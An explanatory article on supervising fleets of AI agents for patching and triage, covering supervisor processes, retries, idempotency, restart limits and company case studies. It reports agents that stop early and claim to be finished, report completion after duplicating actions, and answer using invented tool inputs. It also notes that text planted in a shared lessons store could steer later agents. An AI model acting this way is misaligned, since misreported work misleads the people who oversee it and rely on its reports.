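# Supervised fleets of AI agents for security patching and triage, and the risks of leaving them unattended

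## Agents, fleets and the work they are given

A fleet of AI agents is a set of language-model programs that one team runs at the same time, usually on separate items of the same kind of work, such as one agent per support ticket, security alert or outdated piece of software. Each agent can read data and take actions over many steps. An ordinary program, the supervisor process, assigns the items, starts and stops the agents, and enforces limits on time and cost. People check on the fleet only occasionally. A fleet can clear a backlog that its owners would never have got through by hand, but it can also repeat one mistake on several hundred machines before anyone checks.

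### How an agent works

For years, the word "agent" had no agreed meaning. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes collecting 211 definitions on Twitter before settling on one: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal gives the loop a stopping point.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works through a task. The steps are much the same for other jobs. Suppose an agent is given an alert that a server's disk is nearly full. The program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may request, and the alert. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the largest folders. The program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries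 the model again. The next request might be to open a log file, and the one after that to delete old logs. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

This loop does not distinguish commands that only read from commands that make changes. A command that lists files and one that erases them are both tool calls, and the program runs both in the same way unless someone builds a check between request and execution. The engineer Solomon Hykes presumably had this in mind when he defined an agent, more rudely, as a language model "wrecking its environment in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

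How much harm an agent can do depends on where it runs. A production system is a live system that customers or staff depend on, such as a web shop or the database behind the payroll. Teams usually keep test copies too. An agent that wipes a production system can stop the business, while a wiped test copy takes someone an afternoon to restore.

The model retains nothing of the job from one query to the next, so its only record of the job is the prompt. The prompt grows with every tool result, up to a maximum length called the context window. Vendors measure this in tokens, fragments of text that are often shorter than a word. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists a window of a million tokens for most of its current ones. Its *Parametric memory and context* equates that to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, but an agent that reads server logs can still fill it. Quality may also drop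 well before the limit. In *Subagents* (March 2026), Willison noted that benchmarks frequently showed better results below 200,000 tokens.

When the history grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step Bolin calls compaction. The shorter version can omit something the agent found an hour earlier, such as the fact that the billing system writes to the same disk, and the agent then continues without that information. This is one reason to give each item of work its own agent with an empty context window.

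### What makes a fleet

Each agent in a fleet works on one item. In November 2025, Willison ran a small fleet using only six terminal windows. A new release of Datasette, Willison's open-source data tool, required the same repair in dozens of plugins, so each window ran the same prompt on a different plugin's code. The agents didn't depend on each other, so if one had failed, the other five could still have finished.

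One agent with helpers can look like a fleet on a screen, but the helpers all work on parts of a single job. A lead agent, itself a language model, splits up the job, starts subagents on the pieces and combines their results. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as an isolated copy of the model with its own context window, which returns only its result. Much of the benefit is that bulky material stays out of the lead agent's limited window. The lead agent also judges the results it gets back, whereas a supervisor process can count, time and restart workers but cannot tell whether an answer is right.

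Agents can also talk to each other. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature in which agents claim work from a shared task list and leave messages in one another's mailboxes. This uses many more tokens than a single agent does, and Anthropic advises against it for sequential tasks and work with many dependencies. Willison reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, put hundreds of agents on one project, a web browser written from scratch. He says planner agents created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether the project was complete. Willison calls that a fleet as well. Unlike the six plugins, however, the pieces of the browser had to fit together, which affects nearly everything about how such a system fails.

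Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* bases the choice mainly on who coordinates the work and whether the workers need to communicate with each other. In a fleet, a person or a plain program coordinates the work, and the workers mostly don't communicate. They may also run with no one watching. The background sessions in Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, for example, keep running with no terminal attached, and a person steps in only when one of them needs something.

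### Unattended and autonomous

An agent acts unattended when no person looks at an action before it takes effect. People often call this "autonomous", but that word can also mean that the agent works out its own steps instead of following a script. Software can have either property without the other. An agent might spend an hour choosing which logs to read, decide to restart a database, and then wait at an approval gate, where the action stops until a person or a program allows it. A nightly script that deletes old files runs unattended, although it makes no choices of its own.

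In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision. They define it as how far a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, which is close to "unattended". They grade it by the user's role, from least to most autonomous: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Capability does not determine the grade, so a very capable agent that has to consult its user before each action ranks well below a weak one that works through calculations in the background.

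The term "unattended" is more useful for describing actions than agents, since the same agent can read logs unattended but need approval to restart a server. Every action in Willison's six windows was unattended, because the command included a Codex option that turns off both the approval prompts and the sandbox, which limits what the agent can access. The agents worked on code under version control, so earlier versions remained available.

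It is hard to establish how often agents act unattended in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's own customers and estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way, which does not necessarily mean that a person approved each step. A Claude model classified the calls from the traffic alone. Anthropic could not see whether someone reviewed the work later, and in some cases could not tell a real action from a simulated one. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the figure is a poor guide to what happens when a company leaves agents sorting alerts overnight.

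### Work other than writing software

Coding agents run commands, search text and call other programs, and these tools work as well on a ticket queue, a log archive or a customer database as on source code. *Beyond coding*, a guide for engineers from the software company Software Mansion, describes typical uses outside coding: sorting reported issues, answering support questions, investigating incidents, drafting release notes, and keeping up with outdated or insecure components.

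Much of this is triage, which means deciding which incoming items are real, how urgent they are and who or what should handle them. A triage agent can label a bug report, link it to an earlier report of the same bug and ask the sender for missing details. During an outage, it can read the error trace, compare the timing with recent code changes and identify the likely cause. In Software Mansion's version, the agent does the initial investigation, and an engineer still reviews and approves the changes.

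Patching only sometimes requires writing code. The term here means the whole job of removing a known security flaw, from confirming the flaw to having the fix running on live machines. NIST, the US standards institute, defines patch management for organisations as identifying, prioritizing, acquiring, installing and verifying the installation of patches, updates and upgrades, which does not include writing them. When the flaw is in a supplier's product, the supplier writes the fix, and the customer finds the affected machines, installs the new version and confirms that they are running it. When the flaw is in the customer's own program, or the supplier's new version breaks that program, a person or an agent has to write code.

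### Which tasks suit delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on whether to delegate it. For a fleet, the decision usually depends on whether someone can easily check the result, whether someone can undo the action, and whether the items are independent of each other.

The first requirement for a fleet's work is that results be quick to check, because adding agents increases output but not the number of people. If a result takes an agent four minutes to produce and a person twenty minutes to verify, more agents only lengthen the queue. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that a delegator keep splitting a task until each piece matches an existing check, such as an automated test. This is sound advice for code, but a question like "are these two customers the same person?"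 can't be split into testable pieces.

On reversibility, they contrast deleting a database or sending an external email with flagging a database entry or drafting an email. The text of the two emails may be identical, with only the last step differing. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the tool calls it analysed as irreversible. At that rate, a hundred workers making a hundred calls each would take 80 irreversible actions in one run.

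The evidence on independence comes from experiments that divide a single task among several agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with groups across 260 configurations, holding tools, prompts and computing budget equal. On financial analysis that could be split into parts, the best group arrangement scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On planning where each step constrained the next, every group did worse, by 39% to 70%. They attribute this to coordination, which uses up part of a fixed budget and forces agents to compress what they know into messages that lose detail. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also reports that efficiency changes non-linearly as the number of agents grows, and that unstructured communication adds to the overhead. A fleet avoids most of this overhead by giving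 each worker a whole item, as long as the items are separate. Neither study measured fleets of that kind, so the 80.8% figure can't be used to predict how one would perform.

Four ordinary tasks show how the properties combine.

Labelling support tickets is well suited to a fleet of agents. A person can see in seconds whether "billing" is right and change it with a click, and one ticket's label doesn't affect the next. The weakness is that correcting a label doesn't undo the delay it caused, for example when a report of a break-in is labelled "low priority" and sits for three days.

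Merging duplicate customer records looks just as clerical but is worse on every count. Two entries for J. Martin at one address may be one customer, or a father and daughter, and finding out may take a phone call. Once the merge has overwritten one phone number with another, it can be undone only if the system kept both originals. Merges also interact, so if one worker joins record A to B while another joins B to C, three people's records can end up as one. Agents can still propose pairs and leave the merging to a person, which makes the task much more like labelling.

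Updating a library, a package of other people's code that a program relies on, falls in between. The program's tests run in minutes and catch faults in whatever they cover. Restoring the old version number usually undoes the update, unless the new version has already converted stored data into a format that the old one cannot read. Updates to separate programs rarely interact, but two updates to the same program can each pass the tests alone and fail together.

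Deleting an unused storage volume, a virtual disk rented from a cloud provider, takes one command. Nearly all of the work is in establishing that the volume is unused. A volume that no program has read for 90 days may be abandoned, or it may hold the annual accounts. Deletion is final unless someone made a copy. Volumes are mostly independent of each other, which adds to the risk here because a fleet can delete 400 of them in a few minutes based on the same wrong interpretation of "unused". Detaching each volume and waiting a month before deleting it would remove much of the danger.

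### Docker's fleet

Docker (2026), which makes tools for packaging and running software, describes in a post a fleet that one of its teams built. The fleet runs inside the team's product, an isolated environment for coding agents, so the post is partly an advertisement. It dates from when the fleet was a couple of weeks old.

The fleet has seven roles: build engineer, project manager, product owner, command-line tester, performance tester, upgrade tester and software engineer. Each role is a text file that sets out a persona, its responsibilities and the tools it may use, and the same file works on a developer's laptop and on the company's automated build servers. The number of agents can differ from the number of roles. The build engineer never runs by itself; other roles load its file when they need to compile something. The software engineer scans the code for quality problems every week,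 lists up to five and starts three workers in parallel to fix three of them.

A schedule starts the testers each night, and a person can start the software engineer by putting a particular label on a reported issue. A worker then changes the code and writes a summary, and a separate reviewer agent compares the change with the task and either accepts it or sends it back, for up to five rounds by default. Docker separates the worker from the reviewer so that whoever wrote the code is not the only one to judge it. Both are versions of Claude Opus, though, so they may well share blind spots. An accepted change becomes a pull request, a proposal that the agents always leave for a person to merge into the product.

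That rule makes the fleet's coding work easy to delegate, because the tests and the reviewer provide a first check and a bad pull request can be closed. Docker gives no acceptance rate and says only that not every pull request is merged without changes.

Opening an issue had seemed too harmless to require approval, so the command-line tester could do it unattended. At first it opened one for every unexpected output, including temporary glitches and quirks of the test machines, and the team started ignoring its findings. Getting the fleet to confirm a problem and check for duplicates before filing an issue took longer than building the tester.

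## How a supervisor process runs many agents

Willison could start six agents by hand and see when one of them hung. This doesn't work overnight or when there are too many windows to fit on a screen. In a larger fleet, a supervisor process starts the agents and detects when one hangs. Its design comes mostly from job queues and telephone exchanges.

### The dispatch loop

*An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes Symphony, a supervisor process that starts a Codex agent for every open task on a team's project board at OpenAI. The tasks are mostly programming, but most of the process would work for other tasks, such as responding to an alert that a server's disk is nearly full.

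The alert first enters a queue, a stored list of items waiting for a worker. Symphony uses the project board as the queue and reads it every 30 seconds. It takes urgent tasks first, then older ones, and skips any new task that depends on an unfinished one.

Before starting a worker, the supervisor process records a claim on the alert so that its next pass doesn't start a second worker on it. In many queue systems a claim expires after a set time, say ten minutes, unless the worker renews it. If the worker dies, the claim expires and the alert becomes available again. The time limit is a guess. A slow worker can lose its claim if the limit is too short, and two workers end up clearing the same disk. If the limit is too long, the alert stays claimed by a dead worker while the disk fills. Symphony's claims have no expiry time. One process holds them all in memory and also watches the workers,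 so a limit on how long a worker can go silent serves the same purpose.

The worker then starts in its own sandbox. Symphony gives each task a separate folder and won't launch an agent anywhere else, so workers don't overwrite each other's files. A folder is a weak boundary, and the specification leaves stronger ones to whoever installs Symphony. Sentry, which makes error-monitoring software, runs its agent Junior in cloud sandboxes, according to *Crazy Agent Scale*, Wroblewski's (2026) notes on a practitioners' event. Co-founder David Cramer said this was because local machines ran out of disk space and network ports conflicted. Sandboxes also limit the damage when an agent reads malicious text, but a fleet would need them for these practical reasons even if there were no malicious text in its data.

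The worker needs credentials too, preferably its own, so that the logs identify which actions came from an agent. Junior has a corporate account and an email address but no access to passwords or keys. Symphony similarly withholds the board's access token from the agent. The agent requests a board query, and the program around the agent attaches the token. This keeps the token from leaking, but the agent can still send any query, including one that changes another worker's task.

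A worker must regularly show that it is still running, usually by sending a signal called a heartbeat. In Symphony, any event from the agent counts as a heartbeat. If five minutes pass without one, the supervisor process kills the worker and schedules a retry. It may therefore kill a worker that is waiting six minutes for a slow disk scan, but leave one running that repeats the same useless command every minute.

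The run ends when the worker finishes or fails, or when the supervisor process kills it. After a failure, Symphony waits 10 seconds before the next attempt, then 20, then 40, doubling up to a maximum of five minutes to avoid sending a burst of retries to a struggling service. After a normal finish, it checks the board a second later and starts another session if the task is still open. Whether the work is over therefore depends on the task's status on the board, which the agent usually changes itself, often to one that requests human review. The loop itself does not check whether the disk has free space.

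People can stop a worker by closing its task on the same board. On every pass, before starting anything new, Symphony looks up the tasks of all running workers and kills any worker whose task is closed. If Symphony can't reach the board, the workers keep running, so people can't stop them this way during an outage.

An unattended worker may also stop to ask for approval when nobody is there to answer. The specification requires each installation to decide in advance whether the program will pass the question to a person, answer it automatically or fail the run. In the example for trusted environments, the program approves every command and file change.

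### Limits on time, money and numbers

By default, Symphony runs at most ten agents at once. It limits each turn (one uninterrupted stretch of agent work) to an hour and each worker to 20 turns. A worker can therefore run for up to 20 hours, and another can follow if the task is still open.

Symphony counts tokens but has no setting for a spending cap or a maximum number of retries. If a task fails every time, Symphony tries it again five minutes after each attempt ends, until a person closes it. With five-minute attempts, that is 144 attempts a day. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) gives a figure of 10,000 to 50,000 tokens for operations work that agents orchestrate, and zero for the same work in fixed code. At those rates, one impossible task would use between 1.4 and 7.2 million tokens a day.

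A program that already counts tokens can easily cap each worker's spending by stopping the worker once its total passes a threshold. The fleet also needs an overall cap, because even if every worker stays under a $2 limit, a hundred of them could spend nearly $200 in a morning and then start on the next hundred items.

An agent that checks every minute whether a test has finished incurs the cost of a model call each time. Cramer told the event that Intercom, which makes customer-service software, had reportedly found that about 60% of its token spend went on checks of pull requests. A cheap remedy is to have an ordinary program monitor the pull request and wake the agent only when a test fails or a reviewer leaves a comment.

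The right limits depend on the action. *AnovaX* (Sinha, 2026) describes a voice assistant for a single desktop computer, which is far smaller than a fleet but has unusually explicit limits. An agent has 10 seconds to open an application and 30 seconds to type. A separate part of the program checks every half second for agents past their limit and kills them. At most eight agents run at once, the largest number whose interactions Sinha could follow by eye, and one spoken command can start at most 20. The program allows two retries for opening a web page, since network faults often pass, but none for typing, because repeating a half-finished keypress is worse than failing.

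### Restart limits and Erlang

The rule for when to stop restarting comes from Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges. An exchange handles thousands of calls at once, and a fault in one shouldn't drop the others. Erlang programmers therefore run each call as a separate small process, let a faulty process crash, and have a supervisor restart it from a known good state. Supervisors can also supervise other supervisors, forming a supervision tree. The libraries for building these trees are part of a collection called OTP.

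Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour*, part of the official documentation, describes three main restart strategies. A supervisor can restart only the process that crashed, or that process and all those started after it, or every process in the group. The first suits workers handling separate support tickets. The second makes more sense when each worker uses the previous one's output, because the later workers may have built on a bad result.

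Each supervisor also limits how many restarts can occur within a set period, to stop a process from dying over and over for the same reason. The default is one restart in five seconds. If restarts exceed the limit, the supervisor terminates all its processes and then itself. The supervisor above it either restarts it or terminates too, so the failure moves up the tree until some level can deal with it.

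A restart limit doesn't work if its numbers are badly chosen. If the limit is ten restarts in one second, a process can crash ten times a second forever without exceeding it. Limits also multiply across levels of supervisors. If two levels each allow ten restarts, a faulty process at the bottom can be restarted a hundred times.

Erlang's default restart limit doesn't suit an agent fleet, because an agent that fails after 40 minutes will never restart twice in five seconds and so would never reach it. The period has to be longer than several failed attempts take, so a limit might be three restarts in a day. The supervisor should also count restarts separately for each item. A few unrelated failures an hour are normal among 200 workers, and if they all counted towards one limit, the supervisor would shut down the healthy workers along with the broken ones.

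Giving up on a failing agent isn't always right either. *Wactorz* (2026), a system whose agents write their own code, lets the delay between restarts grow to as much as an hour but never stops trying, because a service the agent needs will usually come back after a failure, whereas an agent shut off for good would stay down until a person noticed. If an agent's code won't compile, waiting can't fix it, so the system reports the problem to the user instead.

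Restarting an agent discards a confused conversation, a benefit that restarts did not have for telephone calls. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026), a design framework for organisations built around agents, recommends starting the replacement from the last accepted checkpoint, with outside evidence of what went wrong and a narrower task. Asking the original agent to reflect harder is less promising, since models are unreliable at correcting themselves without outside feedback. The framework keeps Erlang's restart limit, but uses it to decide when to pass a repeated failure, along with the evidence, to someone else.

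Crash recovery carries over well to agents. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent system built on an OTP supervision tree, which got through 714 timeouts and several crashes without manual intervention during a 23-day deployment. The developers were reporting on their own system, and their recovery counts don't show whether the agents' work was correct.

The analogy with Erlang fails on that last question. A conventional program that receives an impossible value often crashes, which lets the supervisor detect the problem, but a language model tends to write something plausible about the value instead. A supervisor process can detect a crash, a long silence or an exceeded limit. It can't detect the mistake when a worker labels a report of a break-in "low priority" and finishes normally, on time and under budget.

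### What retries can fix

In *LabourCrew*, Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of supervision on a system that answers questions about Bangladesh's labour law. The system splits the work among eleven roles, including an advocate for the worker and another for the employer. Its supervisor is plain code that makes no model calls. They tested four set-ups on the same 500 questions. In the first, the agents ran in sequence and any agent's failure halted the run, which caused 71 runs to fail. A supervisor that isolated failures without retrying cut this to 24. Adding retries cut it to 6, and the full design cut it to 5. Average time per question also fell, from 31.2 to 24.3 seconds, probably because a run that fails partway wastes the work already done.

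Most of the gain came before any retries. When one advocate fails, the system can continue with the other side's arguments and mark the gap, so some of the 47 rescued runs presumably gave one-sided answers. A run counted as a success if it released an opinion with at least one accepted claim, whether or not the opinion was correct. The test also used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, and retries did no harm because answering a legal question changes nothing outside the system. The experiment is good evidence that plain code can keep a run going, but weaker evidence of how many runs a current fleet would save.

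Retries then resolved 18 of the 24 remaining failures, leaving six. If those failures had been pure chance, at a rate of 24 in 500, one more attempt at each should have left about one. The comparison is rough because the numbers are small and the supervisor retries a single failed advocate rather than the whole run. But it fits what Faria and colleagues think happened, which is that retries fixed passing glitches and the remaining questions were harder.

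This distinction determines how much retries help. If 200 of 1,000 tasks fail on the first attempt, and every attempt has an independent 20% chance of failing, then three attempts leave about 8 tasks unfinished (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%).

Now suppose that 10% of the tasks always fail, perhaps because the workers lack a permission they need, and that each attempt at the rest fails one time in nine. The first attempt still fails for 10% + 90% × 1/9 = 20% of tasks. After three attempts, 10% + 90% × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%, remain unfinished.

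| Tasks unfinished, out of 1,000 | Every failure is chance | 10% of tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|
| After one attempt | 200 | 200 |
| After two attempts | 40 | 111 |
| After three attempts | 8 | 101 |

The two fleets look identical after one attempt, but on the second attempt a fifth of the retries fail in one fleet and more than half fail in the other. In the fleet with more failures, a fourth attempt would finish about one more task. The other hundred need a person, a new permission or different instructions, so the supervisor process should stop retrying them as early as possible.

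Retries can do damage if the check on results is weak. Suppose every attempt at those hundred impossible tasks produces a bad result, and the check wrongly passes 5% of bad results. Allowing three attempts per task instead of one raises the number of bad results that get through from five to about 14, and the supervisor process records all of them as finished.

### Actions that are safe to repeat

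Restarting a worker gives it a fresh state but doesn't undo what it has already done. If a worker refunded a customer and then crashed, its replacement may refund the customer again. Some actions are idempotent, meaning that repeating them changes nothing, such as setting a ticket's label to "billing". Issuing refunds, sending emails and creating tickets normally aren't idempotent.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to a request. A service that has already acted on a key returns the original result without repeating the action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, its content and a rounded time. In a fleet, most of these inputs can change between attempts. A replacement worker may have a new identifier, a late retry may fall into the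 next time slot, and a language model rarely writes the same email twice. Any of these changes produces a new key, so the service treats the retry as a new request. A key that the supervisor process derives from the work item and the step, such as "refund for ticket 4012", stays the same across retries.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested what agents do when a request times out and they can't tell whether it took effect. The experiment ran nine recent models through 25,930 episodes with simulated services such as billing, email and tickets, and planted faults in the connection. When a request had gone through but the reply was lost, the six frontier models repeated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before trying again.

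Checking doesn't help if the original request is still on its way, because the agent finds nothing, sends the request again, and both arrive. The same models duplicated the action in 56% of these episodes. They duplicated it in 74% of episodes when the network itself delivered a request twice, since no error appeared to warn them. Li also proves that an agent relying on checks alone can't rule out duplicates unless it knows how long a request might remain in transit. With delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of episodes.

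Once every service accepted idempotency keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or made up a new one for the retry. By contrast, when software automatically resent failed requests, as it commonly does by default, the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Duplicates would be far rarer in ordinary use, because Li planted a fault in nearly every episode. They would also be hard to find, because in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and a supervisor process would have had only that report to rely on.

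### A program or a lead agent in charge

The main reason to put a lead agent in charge of a fleet is that it can judge the workers' answers. The drawbacks are that it makes the fleet less predictable and costs more.

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that loops, branches and stopping rules have to run exactly as written, and that a system which samples its next step can't guarantee this, however capable the model is. A program given a list of 400 tickets goes through all of them, while a lead agent may stop at 380 and report that it has finished. Clement Pang, who built an orchestration system called Intent, said at the event Wroblewski covered that models often stop early because they think they are done, so Intent prompts them whenever a finished task unlocks another. Symphony also began as a lead agent, a Codex session that read the project board and started sub-agents, but its builders write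 that this version "wasn't particularly reliable". The current version is a program with a reference implementation in Elixir, a language that runs on Erlang's virtual machine.

The best controlled comparison is *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026). They used three models from 2025 to translate several hundred old COBOL programs into Python. Fixed code determined the order of steps, the tests and the retries in one condition, while the model chose them in the other. Both conditions used the same prompts, tools and source programs.

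Fixed control used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens than model control. For one group of programs, a successful translation cost about $40 with fixed control and more than $140 with model control. Accuracy hardly differed. With fixed control, the share of test outputs that matched the original was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points higher, and the fifth-percentile result was 0.3 to 1 point higher. But the share of runs that produced a program passing every test was 1.6 to 3.4 points higher with model control. Lwin and Kumar stress the better worst case under fixed control, but with gaps this small, its lower cost is the more convincing argument for it.

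The study compares two ways of running a single job, and COBOL translation has clear stages and ready-made tests that favour fixed control. But a fleet's outer loop is even more regular. Claiming an item, starting a worker and counting its retries require no judgement, so using a model for them adds very little.

The natural way to judge results is for the program to run the loop and call a model at a set point to accept or reject the work, much as Docker's reviewer does. The model can catch some errors that timeouts don't reveal, but not those that fall in any blind spots it shares with the worker. Within a single task, control can be too rigid. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that treating agents as fixed steps in a process proved too limiting, and that they moved to giving each agent an objective and the tools to reach it. Their program still determines which agents run and when it kills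 them.

### Large and overnight runs

Public accounts of large runs mostly come from the people who built the tools. Imbue's *How to usefully run 1,000 agents in parallel* (2026) advertises a talk and the company's own free tool for managing agents, but gives no results from a run of that size. OpenAI reports that merged pull requests rose by 500% on some teams in the first three weeks of its own system, Symphony, but this figure doesn't measure the value of the changes. OpenAI also acknowledges in the same post that engineers could no longer correct an agent midway, and that some results completely failed to do what was intended.

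Vankrunkelsven's *Nightwatch* describes overnight agent work at Conveo, a software company. A person plans a feature in the afternoon and splits it into tickets. A lead agent on a remote machine then starts a worker for each ticket, decides whether to run three or ten at once to stay within the model vendor's rate limits, and combines their changes into one pull request. One run with three agents lasted 7.5 hours and produced about 8,000 lines of code.

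Much of the effort went into keeping the workers going. A stuck worker sends no messages, so a lead agent that only responds to messages would never check on it. The team added a timer that wakes the lead agent every 15 minutes to check for messages and recent changes to the workers' files. Before going to bed, Vankrunkelsven also has the planning agent send the lead agent a test message and waits for the reply.

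By morning, the pull request for that run had passed every automated check. But Vankrunkelsven writes that the first version of a feature "almost always looks horrible", and the team now plans for a round of corrections.

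## Triage of alerts, tickets and data

Triage agents leave less to correct than agents that write code overnight, because they mostly read. They search logs, old tickets and recent changes, then write a summary with a recommendation. A wrong recommendation doesn't by itself change the production system, which is probably why companies hand triage to agents more readily than other operational work. The main danger is that an agent dismisses a real alert and nobody looks at it again.

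### A search among hypotheses

An alert usually reports a symptom. An alert that a service has stopped answering some requests could be caused by a surge in traffic, a fraud attack, a faulty release or a badly set alarm threshold. Each would leave different traces, often in different logs. An investigator tests one hypothesis, drops it if the evidence contradicts it, and uses the result to choose the next search. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu describes good triage as knowing "which five of five hundred questions to ask first".

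A fixed script is poorly suited to investigating alerts because the right order of searches depends on what each one finds. An agent can adapt, but it has to know where to look. STCLab, which makes software for managing web traffic, ran the same alert through the same model with and without runbooks, which are short written guides to particular systems and alerts. It reported in a post for CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, that the agent recognised a known error in three or four tool calls with a runbook, but pursued three explanations over more than 20 steps without one. The most useful lines in the runbooks listed which logs did not exist for a given system. Adding them cut wasted tool calls from 16 to 2 per investigation.

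### Kiro's ticket queue

Somarouthu works on the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, and the team uses Kiro to investigate faults in those servers. The account is a company's report on its own product, but it is unusually detailed.

At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm went off because responses from one of the AI models that Kiro serves were stalling partway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a supervisor process that watches the ticket queues started an agent session for it, as it does for each ticket. The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. It concluded that customers were affected and that the cause was either a production bug or capacity scaling, having ruled out the other explanations. It linked each claim to the query behind it and recommended a next step. The engineer on call decided what to do.

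The agent has 107 playbooks for different situations. To save space in the context window, it loads only an index of them and opens a playbook when a ticket matches it.

The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls. Unattended sessions get read-only access to the company's cloud accounts by default, and a request for administrator rights returns an error. Its other tool calls include posting comments and filing tickets with other teams, which can cause trouble when many agents do it at once. For example, ten agents investigating ten alarms from one outage could file ten tickets about it. To prevent this, Kiro's agents share an escalation tracker that accepts an entry only if no other agent has recorded the same incident, so the other team gets one ticket.

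The agents also share a store of lessons. When an engineer corrects an agent, the system saves the correction and adds it to every future session. For a while, it also saved whatever text was pending when a session was interrupted, so raw ticket comments ended up in the store and later agents took them for operational advice. The team now checks the format of each lesson before saving it and clears out the store every night. The comments got in by accident, but anyone who can write in a ticket or a log could plant such text deliberately.

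Only people may resolve a ticket or change its severity, so an agent can't close a real incident by mistake. An agent may draft a code change without asking, because a person has to review the change anyway. The team also requires the agent to test competing explanations before it states a conclusion, which Somarouthu says helped more than any model upgrade.

In a typical month, the agents complete about 250 investigations unattended, with a median time of 13.6 minutes. Somarouthu doesn't say what share of the diagnoses were right, so it is hard to know how much the engineers should rely on the summaries they read.

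### From triage to repair

Ramp, a financial software company, uses agents both to set up alerts and to investigate them. Ramp Labs' *How we made Ramp Sheets self-maintaining* describes a spreadsheet application with over a thousand monitors, which are rules that raise an alert when, say, errors suddenly increase. Engineers had written ten of them. Now, whenever someone merges a code change, an agent reads it and writes monitors for the new code. This has produced about one monitor for every 75 lines. When a monitor raises an alert, another agent tries to reproduce the problem in a sandbox and proposes a fix, which an engineer reviews before it goes in.

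The system caught 40 real bugs in its first week, each within minutes of a user running into it. But the generated monitors had poor thresholds, and most of the alerts they raised during ordinary use were false. Ramp responded by letting the agent adjust or delete any monitor it judges too noisy.

Wrongly deleting a monitor is worse than wrongly dismissing an alert, because after a dismissal the next alert may still expose the bug, while a deleted monitor sends no more alerts. Ramp Labs describes human review of code changes but not of deleted monitors. It does advise teams to keep the monitoring they wrote themselves, because generated monitors aren't reliable enough to be the only defence.

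Ramp's guard against duplicate fixes has a similar weakness. An agent that proposes a fix puts a link in the monitor's description, and later agents that see the link stop work. The link could hide a second bug that sets off the same monitor while the first fix is waiting for review.

LaunchDarkly, which sells software for switching product features on and off, divides the work of handling alerts among three agents (Salem, *Stories from the Factory Floor*, 2026). The first investigates the alert and, if it has at least medium confidence that the problem is real, writes a repair plan. The second rechecks the evidence and can approve, rewrite or reject the plan. The third makes the change and asks the engineer on call to review it.

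Salem found it harder to pass work between the agents than to get each one to do its job. In the first version, an agent triggered the next one by adding an emoji to a Slack message. Sometimes the trigger failed, and the work stopped without leaving a record to restart it from. The agents now pass work through tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work, so if a step fails, someone can retry it from the ticket.

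The tickets also help the agents recognise repeated alerts. Each failure gets a key made from its stable parts, such as the service, the monitor and the error message without its timestamps. Before opening a ticket, an agent looks for an existing one with the same key. If a person has declined the work on that ticket, the agent should leave it alone. Salem gives declined tickets a different status from those still waiting for a person, because with a shared status the agents would suppress new alerts about a problem that no one had examined.

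### Steps that need no judgement

Agents are less suited to the parts of triage that follow an exact rule. In *Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks*, Will Larson describes an agent that received warnings about insecure software components and was supposed to notify the responsible teams only of those marked "critical". After an upgrade to GPT-5.4, the agent was good at working out who owned each component, which required reading files and recent changes. But it kept including some "high" warnings and occasionally a "medium" one, however often Larson rewrote the instructions.

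The severity was already a field in the data, so filtering by it required no judgment. Larson moved that step into ordinary code, which now discards everything below critical and passes the rest to an agent that looks for the owner. Larson says the filter hasn't failed since. The earlier version was usually right, but Larson hadn't dared to roll it out widely because colleagues would soon have complained about messages that didn't concern them.

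*Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Michigan and General Motors, shows how an agent can go wrong even when all its data are correct. The researchers gave agents access to an existing program that estimates tool wear from sensor readings during welding, then asked them questions about small batches of welds, such as which of eight was made with the most worn tool. They computed the right answers from the same program's output, so any error had to come from how the agent collected or combined the readings.

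In July 2026, they gave six models six such questions, three times each. Three Anthropic models answered all 54 correctly, and OpenAI's o4-mini got 17 of 18. The older GPT-4.1 mini got 12 of 18 and GPT-4.1 only 7. The researchers then repeated four of the questions and traced the causes of all 15 failures in the 72 attempts. In ten failures, the agent never got a reading that determined the answer. In four, it had the right reading but named the wrong weld, and in one it made up inputs for a tool and answered despite the error messages. The two GPT-4.1 models accounted for 13 of the 15 failures.

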